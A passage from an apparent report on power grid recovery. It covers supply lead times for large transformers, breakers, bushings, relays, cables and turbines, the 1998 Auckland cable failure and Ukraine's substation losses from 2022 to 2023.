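| Mid-2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks |
| Mid-2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks |
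| May 2026 | Some high-capacity units | Up to 4 years |
| September 2026 | Transformers for substations and generators | About 3 to 4 years |
| November 2026 | Transformers, average | 2.5 years |

The figures up to 2024 come from NIAC and those for 2025 from Wood Mackenzie's survey. Daryl Walcroft of the consultancy PwC gave the four-year maximum in Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). The September range is a Department of Energy estimate quoted in Kizhakedath's *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (2026). The last figure is from the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). It is almost exactly 128 weeks, the 2025 average, so it may repeat that average rather than be a new measurement.

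Size explains much of the spread. Wood Mackenzie seems to count transformers of about 10 MVA and up as power transformers. That is a tenth of the threshold for a large one, so its average includes many machines that are easier to build. Kizhakedath reports that the shortage is especially severe at 100 MVA and above. The average wait for a large power transformer is therefore probably longer than 128 weeks.

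News reports in November 2026 said that lead times had risen from six months to more than two years. That comparison seems to come from a 2024 national laboratory study of distribution transformers, the much smaller units near customers, so it is a poor guide to the wait for a 300-ton power transformer. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites the same laboratory for a fourfold increase in lead times, to two years.

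Lead times also vary by factory. In 2024, when the average was 120 weeks, one American plant quoted five years, and some data center developers looked to China for faster delivery. A utility that has already reserved a production slot may wait half as long as a new customer at the same factory.

The average lead time rose by 70 weeks between 2021 and 2024 but by only 8 in the following year, which suggests that the steepest part of the increase is over. Waits for the largest units show little sign of falling yet. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a July 2026 review by the lender CoBank, which found lead times of three or four years for some equipment that once took less than one. An owner who loses a large transformer today should probably plan on waiting two and a half to four years for a replacement.

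Prices have risen as well. Wood Mackenzie found increases of 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for generator step-up units between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a power transformer that cost $4 million in 2019 would now cost about $7 million. An engineer at Burns & McDonnell told Reuters in May 2026 that prices had gone up by about 80 percent in five years. The Congressional Research Service reports a 40 percent increase from 2020 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation. General prices rose by about a fifth over those years, so the unadjusted increase was roughly 70 percent, fairly close to the other estimates.

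Generator step-up units had the longest wait and the fastest growth in demand, 274 percent since 2019, yet their prices rose less. Manufacturers seem to ration them partly by making customers wait. In an emergency, a buyer who offers more money may therefore be bidding for a production slot that another customer already holds.

### Data centers in the queue

Data centers need their own substations, and the power plants built to supply them need step-up transformers. Demand also comes from replacing old equipment, protecting against extreme weather and connecting new power plants, according to Foley & Lardner. Data center developers are unusually rich and impatient customers, and Reuters reports that they often pay large premiums or buy production slots well in advance, sometimes before they have a project to use them. Meta has signed an agreement with Trench to reserve bushings for its data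 centers.

Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, expects transformers to go first to whoever can pay the highest premium, and asks whether that will be "a mom-and-pop utility or a big data center corporation" (Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). If a finished data center would earn $1 million a day once it had power, its developer could pay $10 million extra to get a transformer 11 days sooner and still make money. A small utility would have to justify the same premium to its regulator or members. Dvorkin told Trapnell (2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*) that these premiums end up on electricity bills, and that the shortage also raises the cost of parts and repairs for existing transformers.

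The demand can also help recovery, because advance sales of production slots give manufacturers the financial certainty to expand, and a larger industry can build more replacements after an attack. For now, though, the growth of AI lengthens the wait for a new transformer, including after an AI-enabled attack.

### The steel in the core

A transformer's core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, which ordinary steel cannot replace. Mills must roll and heat the metal so that its crystals line up in one direction, and few companies can do this well. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer, as Foley & Lardner notes, and U.S. transformer factories import the rest of what they use. According to the Department of Energy's July 2024 report on large transformers, one top grade comes only from Japan.

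*Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion article by a company president, describes core steel mills as already at capacity. If so, unless a mill expands, a new transformer factory has to take steel from existing ones and total output cannot rise. Copper for the windings is also scarce, but it has many suppliers and a transformer manufacturer can outbid builders and carmakers for it, whereas the only other buyers to outbid for core steel are makers of electrical equipment.

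Figures for how much core steel the United States imports are easy to misread, and the percentages in the July 2024 report conflict. The steel enters the country as sheet, as finished cores and inside complete transformers, and the percentage depends on which of these are counted. Suppose American buyers acquire transformers containing 100 tons of core steel. Eighty tons arrive inside imported transformers. American factories use the other 20 tons, 5 in imported cores, 5 as imported sheet and 10 as sheet from the domestic mill. Imports are then 90 percent of all the core steel, 50 percent of the core steel American factories use, and a third of the sheet they use.

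| What the percentage covers | Imported | Total | Import share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet bought by American transformer factories | 5 tons | 15 tons | 33 percent |
| All core steel in American-built transformers | 10 tons | 20 tons | 50 percent |
| All core steel in transformers bought by Americans | 90 tons | 100 tons | 90 percent |

All three percentages would be correct, though someone comparing them might think two were mistakes. The middle one is the most useful for judging whether American factories could keep working if imports stopped. In this case, they would lose half their steel, and probably a larger share of the top grade.

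A buyer in a hurry can sometimes accept a lower grade of core steel. Under the cost assumptions in ABB's 2018 study, losing an extra tenth of a percent in a 300 MVA transformer costs about $130,000 a year, which is little compared with a year of power shortages in a city. But a core made of poorer steel may have to be heavier, which could make the transformer too large to fit under the bridges on its route.

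Scrap from destroyed transformers would not quickly relieve a shortage of core steel, because ordinary remelting destroys the alignment of the steel's crystals. A factory could save more steel by putting new windings on a core that survived. Reuters found developers already refurbishing old transformers while they waited for new ones.

### Who builds the largest transformers

The United States bought about 750 large power transformers in 2019. It imported 82 percent of them, or roughly 615, and American factories made the other 135 or so. A newer estimate from the Climate Leadership Council, based on Wood Mackenzie's work, puts the imported share at roughly 80 percent. The country's dependence on imports has therefore hardly changed, although manufacturers have announced many new plants.

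| Country | Some manufacturers | Role in American supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Prolec | Largest source of imports |
| South Korea | HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung, LS Electric | Exports very high-voltage units and owns American plants |
| Germany and Switzerland | Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy | Global firms building new American plants |
| Turkey | Astor Enerji | $769 million in contracts for 2026 to 2028 |
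| Brazil | WEG | Exports to the United States and has an American plant |
| China | TBEA, China XD | Very large industry that American utilities mostly avoid |

Hitachi Energy is based in Switzerland but belongs to the Japanese company Hitachi. *Transformer Orders in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) lists it, HD Hyundai Electric and the American company GE Vernova as winners of this year's orders.

Mexico supplied 39 percent of the high-voltage transformers that the United States imported in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie data in Utility Dive. It accounted for 34 percent of the value of transformer imports of all sizes in the year to July 2026. Its factories can deliver overland, which avoids the delays and hazards of shipping by sea. The United States already buys about 95 percent of Mexico's transformer exports, so American orders probably take up most of the capacity that Mexican factories do not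 need for their own market.

South Korean manufacturers are especially important suppliers of the highest-voltage transformers. In November 2025, one of them, LS Electric, announced a $312 million contract to supply an American utility with 525 kV transformers to power a data center. Deliveries run from 2027 to 2029, so even a customer spending that much must wait more than a year.

Chinese manufacturers build transformers for lines of up to 1,000 kV, above the American maximum of 765 kV. They might have free capacity when others do not, but politics limits how much they can help. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14420, which lets the government block foreign grid equipment that it considers a security or supply-chain risk. The order could affect suppliers from 24 countries, but nearly all the imports that Wood Mackenzie identified as exposed came from China. Ben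 Boucher, an analyst at the firm, said utilities had largely stopped buying Chinese equipment after earlier restrictions, so the order would affect data centers most. Many of them will now turn to the Korean and Mexican factories that utilities use.

Buyers who avoid Chinese transformers may still depend on China for materials used by factories elsewhere. The Climate Leadership Council compares this with rare-earth magnets, where China tried in October 2025 to restrict foreign products containing materials it had processed. China has since paused those controls.

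Tariffs raise the price of imported transformers and of domestic ones that contain foreign steel or copper. In 2025, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 50 percent on copper and extended its steel and aluminum duties to hundreds more products. Tariffs may encourage manufacturers to build plants in the United States, but they make replacements more expensive in the years before those plants open.

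### New factories

Manufacturers have committed almost $2 billion to North American transformer production since 2023, according to Power Magazine. Much of it is for medium-sized or small transformers, which will not help a utility that has lost a 500 kV one. These are the projects that matter most for large units:

| Plant | Expected opening | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Large power transformers, eventually 57 a year |
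| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | 2028 | Large power transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | 2029 | 10 to 160 MVA, up to 230 kV |
| Trench, Charlotte, North Carolina | Opened July 2026 | Bushings, with 765 kV models from early 2028 |

Reuters reported in May that the Siemens plant would open this year, while Foley & Lardner expected production to start in early 2027. Hitachi's Virginia plant should become the largest US factory for large transformers. The company is also spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple output at its plant in Varennes, Quebec.

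The Mississippi plant is the most expensive of the three American transformer factories in the table, at $528 million. It will build nothing above 160 MVA or 230 kV, as Kowalski (2026) notes in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*, so only its largest units will count as large power transformers. It could still help indirectly if it takes orders for medium-sized units away from factories that can build bigger ones.

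The other two plants may not be able to build 500 or 765 kV transformers, since a 100 MVA, 230 kV unit also counts as "large". To build for 500 or 765 kV, a factory needs taller halls, stronger cranes and a laboratory that can test at much higher voltages, so a plant equipped for lower voltages cannot simply switch after an attack. Hyosung advertises its existing Memphis plant as able to build 765 kV transformers, but the United States has few such factories.

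The plant's full output of 57 transformers a year is about 8 percent of what American buyers acquired in 2019. Wood Mackenzie estimates that demand for power transformers has since risen by 119 percent. If demand for large ones grew at the same rate, it is now about 1,640 a year, and the plant could meet 3.5 percent of it. The country would need more than 20 such plants to replace its imports.

A new plant also takes time to reach full output, because the manufacturer has to train winders and prove the plant's quality to customers. Trench built its bushing factory in just over 15 months but is introducing the higher-voltage models over the following year and a half. Michael Novev of Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that current expansions were unlikely to close the gap within five years, mainly because demand kept growing. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* also finds that the announced investments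 are not enough on their own.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

In November 2026, Yao and Dvorkin, two researchers at Johns Hopkins, published the most detailed public forecast of the shortage, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They estimated how much equipment the United States would need each year until 2030 and whether the country would have enough metal to build it.

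They began with forecasts of new power plants. In their model, each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA) of transformers: 1.1 at the power plant, 2.25 in transmission and 2.32 in distribution. They then added replacements for old transformers. The share of transformers that has failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

where α is 49.6 years and β is 4.6 in the main version. About 31 percent fail by age 40 and half by age 46.

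Next, they estimated the metal needed, at 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA of transformers. They used a global trade database to estimate the supply, assuming that grid equipment gets 4.6 percent of the materials used by the wider electrical machinery industry. The model divides the metals so that all types of equipment grow together as far as possible, then gives grid transformers priority over inverters and equipment for data centers. The shortfall is the equipment that cannot be made with the remaining metal.

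| Scenario for 2030 | Shortfall of grid transformers |
|---|---|
| Moderate growth in demand | None |
| High growth | 14.5 percent |
| High growth, with transformers wearing out sooner | 12.6 percent |
| High growth, with better use of existing transformers | 5.0 percent |
| High growth and a trade disruption | 25.0 percent |

Shorter lifetimes reduce the 2030 shortfall because more replacements happen before 2025. In the fourth scenario, operators adjust each transformer's load limit to its actual temperature, which cuts the need for new transformers by 10 percent. The trade disruption removes 70 percent of the materials supplied by countries outside the main American alliances and trade agreements. Copper runs short first, in 2027. If its supply increases, steel soon becomes the limiting material.

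A shortfall of 14.5 percent means that some buyers wait longer for a transformer, not that they never get one. If factories fill 85.5 of every 100 orders in a year, the other 14.5 need about nine more weeks of production. With a 25 percent shortfall, the backlog is about 17 weeks. This backlog would add to the existing queue and grow with each further year of shortage.

The forecast is weaker evidence about large power transformers than about grid equipment in general. About 41 percent of the transformer capacity in the model is for distribution, and the model's material figures seem to describe small units. By those figures, a 300 MVA transformer would contain 309 tons of steel, but the Department of Energy estimates that the whole machine weighs about 170 tons. The copper figures are also hard to reconcile, though they may measure different things. The transformers built in 2030 in the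 model would need around 42,000 tons of copper, while the paper's figure for all grid equipment that year is 9,200 tons.

More fundamentally, the model leaves out factory capacity. Yao and Dvorkin use metal supply as a substitute because manufacturers keep their capacity data private, and they warn that factory limits could make real shortages worse. The model also treats all steel as one material, with American sources supplying about 79 percent of it in 2030, so it misses the bottleneck in core steel. It projects no shortage of grid transformers before 2030, whereas Wood Mackenzie estimated a shortage of power transformers of 30 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. Wood Mackenzie's two estimates may not be directly comparable, but buyers are already waiting. The limit today is more likely to be factory slots, parts and specialized steel than the total supply of metal.

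Press reports attributed up to two-thirds of the expected shortage to data centers (Tuddenham; Trapnell). The closest number in the paper is 67.1 percent, but that is the share of equipment for data centers and electric vehicle chargers that would go unbuilt in 2030 under high growth. That unbuilt equipment makes up only about 15 percent of the total shortage, or 42 of 270 GVA. Data centers also cause some of the remaining shortage because they need new power plants and lines, but the paper does not calculate how much.

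The model gives grid transformers priority, which may also be optimistic. Dvorkin expects sellers to serve the highest bidder, which would leave utilities with a larger share of the shortage than in his model.

### The argument that buyers cause the delay

Patrick Tarver, who sells transformers from several manufacturers, told Power Magazine that "there is not a shortage". He claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He says utilities wait longer because their lists of approved suppliers and layers of management keep them from considering any but the largest few manufacturers.

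Tarver may start counting lead time later than Wood Mackenzie does. Adding 16 weeks for design brings his offer to between 68 and 77 weeks, which is still about a year faster than the 2025 average. As a broker, he has a financial interest in the argument because he adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price, and his offer does not show how many transformers he could deliver on those terms. A few open slots at smaller factories would be enough for him to supply his own customers that quickly, even if the country as a whole could not get transformers that fast.

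Other buyers pay for slots without having a project, which suggests that capacity really is short, since they would have little reason to do this if they could get a transformer in a year whenever they needed one. But data center developers found faster suppliers in China, which supports Tarver's point that some capacity lies outside the usual supplier lists. Utilities have good reasons for many of their rules, including cybersecurity and the need for transformers to work for decades. Procurement probably explains why some utilities wait much longer than others, while a lack of capacity explains most of the increase in waits since 2021.

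Approving a manufacturer can take months, so a utility should approve several before it needs a transformer. If each manufacturer independently has a 10 percent chance of having an early production slot, the chance of finding at least one slot is 27 percent with three approved manufacturers and 65 percent with ten.

### Moving an emergency order up the queue

A utility that loses a transformer can ask a manufacturer to build its replacement in a slot reserved for something else. This is easiest if the slot is its own. Otherwise, it has to persuade or pay another customer to wait. Using the earlier example, and assuming that engineers can check an existing design in four weeks, these are the approximate times to delivery:

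| Type of order | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Normal place in the queue | 128 |
| Immediate slot, but bushings take two years | 130 |
| Immediate slot, with steel and parts available | 46 |
| The same, using an existing design | 34 |
| Another buyer's transformer, ready for testing | 10 |

An immediate factory slot can save a year and a half, but it saves no time if the bushings take two years, because the factory still has to test and ship the transformer after they arrive. Utilities that keep spare bushings for repairs could use them for the new transformer if they fit. Core steel is easier to redirect because it arrives as sheet, and a factory can cut it for a different order if the grade is suitable.

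After the North Hyde fire in March 2025, National Grid planned to have a replacement transformer running by early 2026. That is much faster than the average wait and suggests that a large owner can sometimes replace a transformer in about a year, though National Grid may already have had a suitable unit or one on order.

The quickest way to get a new transformer would be to buy one that is almost finished. If American buyers take 750 large transformers a year and each spends 23 weeks in the factory, about 330 are being built for them at any time. Few would suit a particular site, because most are custom designs. The customers waiting for them may also need them just as badly. A searchable list of these units, with their voltages, ratings and impedances, would let an owner identify within hours the few that fit.

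In an emergency, the kind of transformer ordered matters more than the number. Fifty orders would equal three and a half weeks of American purchases at the 2019 rate, so the world's factories could fill them with a modest delay to other customers. American factories built only about 135 in 2019, so fifty orders would take up more than four months of their output at that rate. If all fifty were for 500 or 765 kV transformers, only a few factories could build them, and the last could take years even with complete priority.

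Governments may be able to make domestic manufacturers fill emergency orders first, but the US government cannot directly order a factory in Mexico or South Korea to do so. If only one country were attacked, goodwill and money would probably secure it some early production slots at foreign factories. An AI-enabled attack on several countries at once would be harder to recover from, because each government would want its own factories to serve its own utilities first. AI might help engineers adapt designs and check drawings, which could save some of the 16 weeks in the example.

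## Other equipment that can hold up recovery

A new transformer can restore supply only when the equipment around it is also ready. It needs a line or cable on each side, a breaker, relays, and measuring devices that send readings to the relays. If the breaker is missing, engineers will normally leave the transformer off, because an uninterrupted fault could destroy it.

### Finding the part that arrives last

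To see what will delay a site most, planners list every item it needs and find the fastest way to get each one working, whether by repair, a spare, a workaround or a new order. The site's recovery date depends on the item that takes longest. The times in this invented example are in weeks and include installation.

| Item | Repair | Spare | New order | Workaround | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
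| Transformer | Impossible | 8 | 150 | None | 8 |
| Breaker | Impossible | None | 130 | 1, using a neighboring breaker | 1 |
| Instrument transformers | Impossible | 3 | 40 | None | 3 |
| Relays | 2 | 4 | 20 | None | 2 |
| Underground cable | 12 | None | 150 | 5, using a temporary overhead line | 5 |

A new breaker would take two and a half years, but the site can do without one after a week. The transformer is ready last, in week 8. If there is no room for an overhead line, the cable is ready last, in week 12, and paying extra to get the transformer two weeks sooner does not speed up recovery.

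Some jobs also have to wait for others. Technicians cannot finish testing the relays until the instrument transformers are in place, so if the tests take a week, the relays are ready in week 4 rather than week 2. After a widespread attack, planners must count each shared spare only once.

### High-voltage circuit breakers

A high-voltage breaker pulls its contacts apart within a few hundredths of a second and puts out the resulting arc, usually in pressurized gas. Gunfire, explosions or fire can crack its insulators or let the gas escape. Opening a breaker on command does not normally damage it.

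At the end of 2023, buyers waited an average of 151 weeks for a high-voltage breaker, more than double the wait a year earlier, and 127 weeks for a power transformer, according to Wood Mackenzie. By mid-2026, both took two to three years in Europe and North America, about twice as long as in 2019, according to figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy reported in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. In July 2026, CoBank reported waits of three or four years for breakers and switchgear as well as transformers, though factories are gradually expanding.

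Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives a much lower figure, an average of 44 weeks for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025. Switchgear includes breakers and other switches, and the study's "high-voltage" category covers only 16 to 75 kV, so the average is probably a poor guide for a breaker on a 230 or 500 kV line. The study also put American demand for high-voltage breakers 20 percent above supply in 2025 and found limited investment in new capacity.

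Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric are among the main makers of high-voltage circuit breakers. Utilities often keep a few spare breakers, which are easier to share than transformers. A breaker rated for a higher voltage or a larger fault current than the site needs usually works if crews can fit it to the foundation and connections. Many substations also let operators route power through a neighboring breaker. One fault then disconnects more equipment, but most owners would accept that for a few months.

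### Bushings and instrument transformers

A transformer cannot run without its bushings, which can take up to two years to arrive. Trench's new Charlotte factory will help, but not quickly. Trench initially planned to make 3,500 bushings a year there, according to Power Magazine. A three-phase transformer needs at least six, so the plant could equip fewer than 600 transformers a year, about a third of the estimated American demand for large ones. Trench has also bought another company's insulator production to secure its supply. Hitachi Energy is another large bushing maker. An owner without a spare may be able to take a bushing from a ruined transformer of the same design.

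Instrument transformers are small transformers that reduce currents of thousands of amperes, or voltages of hundreds of kilovolts, to levels that relays and meters can measure. Most stand outdoors on insulating columns, which bullets, fires and earthquakes can break. Trench, Hitachi Energy and the Spanish company Arteche make them. Trench's chief executive told Power Magazine that bushings have a longer wait than instrument transformers or reactors, so an instrument transformer probably takes less than two years to arrive. Utilities often stock them. Some breakers and bushings have built-in current transformers, and engineers can sometimes connect the relays to those instead, after checking the ratio and changing the relay settings.

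### Protective relays and control devices

A digital relay costs thousands of dollars, and a technician can carry one in a car. The main makers include Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, Siemens, Hitachi Energy and GE Vernova. Wood Mackenzie's published lead times do not cover relays, but a new one probably takes weeks or months to arrive. Utilities keep spares, so a single failure is a minor problem.

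Spares stocked for routine failures can fall far short when many devices fail at once. Suppose a utility has 2,000 relays of one model at 100 substations, and 1 percent of them fail each year. A stock of 100 spares would last five years. If an attacker used a flaw in that model to ruin all 2,000, the same stock would replace only 5 percent of them. The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms showed that attackers can disable controllers at many sites at once.

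More spares would solve only part of the problem, because a relay must be set up before it works properly. Technicians load its firmware (built-in software), then settings written for that site. The settings determine how large a current must be, and how long it must last, before the relay acts. Engineers coordinate them so that the relay nearest a fault acts first. With the wrong settings, a fallen branch could black out a whole district, or a transformer could burn before anything disconnected it. Finally, technicians feed test currents into the relay and check that the right breaker opens.

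If a two-person team can do all this for two relays a day, 25 teams would need 40 days to replace 2,000 relays, even if every replacement were already in a warehouse. Teams could work faster where the attack only erased software, since they would not have to rewire anything. But they should not reload the old firmware if it contains the flaw. The manufacturer may need days or weeks to correct it, and until then the owner can run the relays disconnected from the network.

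The work also depends on good records. An owner with offline copies of its relay settings can load them immediately if they match the current wiring. If the attacker destroyed the only copies, engineers have to recalculate the settings, which requires an accurate model of the surrounding grid. AI could help defenders by comparing thousands of settings files with approved versions or converting settings for a different maker's relay, but someone still has to visit each substation and test the result.

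Manual operation is a good substitute for a lost controller but not for a lost relay. A person can close a breaker on instructions from the control room, but cannot detect a short circuit and open a breaker within a tenth of a second. Utilities therefore often give important lines and transformers two separate sets of relays. If the sets come from different makers, an attack on one model leaves the other working, and operators can usually keep the equipment in service while technicians replace the disabled set. Using two makers requires more training and a wider range of spares.

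### Direct-current converter stations

High-voltage direct-current lines carry power over long distances, under the sea, or between grids that are not synchronized, such as those of Texas and its neighbors. A converter station at each end changes alternating current to direct current or back, using stacks of electronic switches called valves. Fire can destroy the valves, and a cooling or control failure can shut down a station even if its main equipment is undamaged.

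The International Energy Agency (2025) describes high-voltage direct current (HVDC) converters as highly customized. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova build most of those outside China. Replacing a complete converter station would probably take several years. Its transformers are especially hard to replace because another utility is unlikely to own one that fits. Owners therefore commonly buy a spare transformer and spare valve parts with the station.

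Many links have two halves that can run separately, so losing one leaves about half the capacity. If both fail, operators rely on ordinary lines and local power plants. That may be expensive, but customers lose power only if the region doesn't have enough without the link.

### Underground and subsea cables

Cables carry power where overhead lines are impractical, mainly through cities and under water. Excavators, ships' anchors, earthquakes and overheating can damage them. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch damaged 30 of the city's 60 kilometers of 66 kV cable but severely damaged only 4 of its 314 substations, according to Engineering New Zealand's *New Zealand Power Failures* (2022).

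In most cable repairs, crews find the fault, cut out the damaged piece and join in a spare length, so owners usually store some cable and the parts for joints. Repairs at sea also need a suitable ship. *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, a November 2025 article by Bazilian and Baker, puts the number of cable-laying vessels worldwide at fewer than 50.

If a long section is beyond repair, the wait is much longer. Bazilian and Baker give more than two years for high-voltage direct-current cable, while the IEA found waits of more than five years. The lower figure seems to cover manufacturing, and the higher one probably includes the wait for a production slot. Prysmian of Italy, Nexans of France and Furukawa Electric of Japan are the largest makers by revenue. A new cable factory takes three to four years to build, so buyers cannot expect new capacity in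 time for an emergency.

### Auckland, 1998

Four cables supplied central Auckland. One pair had failed by February 9, 1998, and a third cable failed ten days later, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2018). Engineers at the local utility, Mercury Energy, believed the fourth could safely carry more load while they repaired the others, but it failed at 5:30 p.m. on February 20.

The recovery was held up by the loss of the cables that fed the city's transformers, not by a shortage of transformers. Mercury concentrated on repairing the cables, but the repairs it completed soon failed. By the next morning Geoff Hunt, who managed the maintenance contractor Alstom, had decided that the cables might not be reliable and marked out a temporary 110 kV overhead line on a road map. Mercury was not interested at first, but approved the line four days later, after the energy minister and the national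 grid company intervened. About a week after that, it acknowledged that restoring power with the cables would take at least eight more weeks.

Alstom had quoted ten weeks for the line, but its crews and subcontractors finished it in 18 days. The 11-kilometer route included a disused rail tunnel, and the crews also had to alter the transformers' connections to take an overhead line. The grid company supplied much of the hardware by delaying its own projects. If the 18 days began with the approval, the line was ready about 23 days after the last cable failed, and the four-day wait for approval took up about a sixth of that time.

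Meanwhile, aircraft brought in diesel generators, which crews set up on footpaths and in parking lots, and a ship with a gas turbine supplied power from the port. These supplies and compensation to customers cost Mercury well over NZ$120 million, according to Modern Power Systems' *Could it happen to you*. The temporary line cost about NZ$500,000 a day, or NZ$9 million if spending stayed at that rate for all 18 days. Starting a second plan before the repairs failed would have cost little compared with the losses it could have reduced.

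Accounts of the outage's length differ because supply returned gradually. Modern Power Systems' *Lessons from Auckland* gives 29 days, and New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, gives five weeks. Leyland's *Auckland Central Business District supply failure* (1998) describes three weeks of minimal supply, then at least another month of shortages. In early April there was enough power, but one more failure could have caused another shortage.

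The cause matters for planning because the four cables did not fail independently. Engineering New Zealand blames heavy loads in a hot, dry summer, along with poor installation and maintenance. Webster and Merry report that the official inquiry rejected the weather as the cause, since the soil was within the makers' limits and demand was below the cables' official capacity. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the official capacity was overstated. Mercury's predecessors had underestimated how poorly the sand around the cables carried heat away, so the cables ran hotter than expected. Each failure then put more load on the rest. Because the cables shared a weakness, as 2,000 relays of one model would, having four of them provided less redundancy than it appeared to.

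### Large turbines and generators

A turbine turns a generator, which produces electricity. Fire, explosions, lubrication failure or severe mechanical stress can wreck either machine, as the Aurora test did on a small scale. Repairs often take months because crews must open a heavy machine and may need new blades or windings.

A new large gas turbine can take longer to get than a transformer. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). Mitsubishi, the third big maker, plans to double its capacity but had a backlog of 35 gigawatts of large turbines (Penrod, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026).

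The three backlogs add up to about 220 gigawatts. Wang and Xu (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, estimate the same companies' confirmed orders at only 157 gigawatts, up from 89 a year earlier. The larger total probably includes reservations that customers have not yet turned into orders. Some of those customers might give up their places to an emergency buyer. The queue is unlikely to disappear soon, since expanding production takes three to five years and Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, which gives buyers another supplier (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

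Plant owners rarely keep a whole spare turbine, though many keep blades and other parts, and some share spare rotors. Other power plants are the main backup, so losing one turbine usually raises costs rather than cutting off customers. Losing many would cause shortages, which operators could reduce with batteries, retired plants that still work and cuts in demand.

### How the waits compare

| Equipment | Wait for a new one | Usual spares | Main workaround |
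|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 2.5 to 4 years (2026) | Some, often a poor fit | Reroute power or overload other transformers |
| High-voltage breaker | 2 to 3 years (mid-2026) | A few, fairly interchangeable | Use a neighboring breaker |
| Bushing | Up to 2 years (September 2026) | Some, often for one design | Take one from a ruined transformer |
| Instrument transformer | Probably under 2 years (2026) | Often in stock | Use one built into a breaker or bushing |
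| Relay or controller | Probably weeks to months | Enough for ordinary failures | Second set of relays; manual operation for controllers |
| Direct-current converter station | Probably several years | One transformer and valve parts | Run at half power or use other lines |
| High-voltage direct-current cable | 2 to more than 5 years (2025) | Short lengths and joints | Repair it or build an overhead line |
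| Large gas turbine | 3 to 5 years (2026) | Parts, rarely a whole machine | Use other power plants |

The large transformer is still the item most likely to delay recovery at a badly damaged substation, because a new one takes a long time to get and spares often do not fit. Breakers take almost as long to buy, but owners can more easily borrow or bypass them. That advantage shrinks if an attack destroys a whole yard, which Russian strikes have threatened to do by hitting switchgear and relays along with transformers. Future shortages may also be worse for other equipment than for transformers, which get first priority for metal in the Johns Hopkins forecast.

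After an AI-enabled cyberattack that left the heavy equipment intact, relays and controllers would most likely be the bottleneck. Technicians' time would limit how fast they could be replaced, but an owner can add technicians within weeks by borrowing staff. A breaker could not be produced that quickly, even with extra staff.

An owner replacing a burnt-out switchyard should therefore order the breakers and bushings on the same day as the transformer. If the owner waits two years to order a breaker that takes three years to arrive, a transformer that arrives in year three will stand idle until year five.

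## Keeping a grid running through repeated losses: Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine has repeatedly had to replace transformers, breakers and relays at the same time after attacks on its grid. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, had 240 units of transformer equipment when Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. By spring 2025 it had lost more than 150 of them and restored more than 100, according to UNN's *Over 60 out of 95 Ukrenergo facilities damaged due to Russian shelling* (2025). There is no public record of another modern grid losing so many.

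Missiles and drones caused these losses, so Ukraine's experience is evidence of how a country copes after losing transformers, but not of whether a cyberattack could destroy them.

### The strikes on transmission substations, 2022 to 2023

In the first months of the invasion, Russia mainly struck refineries and fuel depots. On October 10, 2022, it turned to the power grid, and within two weeks it had damaged about 40 percent of Ukrenergo's substations. *UA energy infrastructure restoration needs*, an appeal for equipment from that autumn, says the company had used up its emergency stock. Ukrenergo needed 11 single-phase autotransformers for 750 kV, enough for nearly four three-phase banks, as well as 16 autotransformers for 330 kV and 6 for 220 kV. Some of these were to refill the stock, so the list doesn't show how many transformers were destroyed. It also includes dozens of breakers and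 at least 49 sets of relays and control devices.

In November 2022, strikes blew up two 250-tonne autotransformers at a site that had supplied power to parts of two southern regions, according to Ukrinform's *Russians destroy energy facility providing power supply for two regions* (2022). Between October 10 and the end of the year, the average household went without power for a total of five weeks, or about 42 percent of the time, according to the United Nations Development Programme's damage assessment, *Towards a Green Transition of the Energy Sector in Ukraine* (2023).

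The assessment's detailed chapter shows that 42 of 94 substations were damaged or destroyed. The summary calls them "crucial high-voltage transformers", but many of the substations have several transformers. By the end of March 2023, Ukrenergo had fully restored 29 of the 42 and partly restored the other 13. Shortages had mostly ended by mid-February, and operators imposed no rotating cuts in March or April.

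Factories could not have built many large transformers in that time. At several sites, crews had to replace only instrument transformers and other small equipment near the main units. Milder weather, better air defense and lower demand also helped. By November 2023, 95 percent of Ukrenergo's substations were working again, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrenergo restores operation of 95% of electrical substations* (2023).

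### Power plants and local networks, 2024 to 2025

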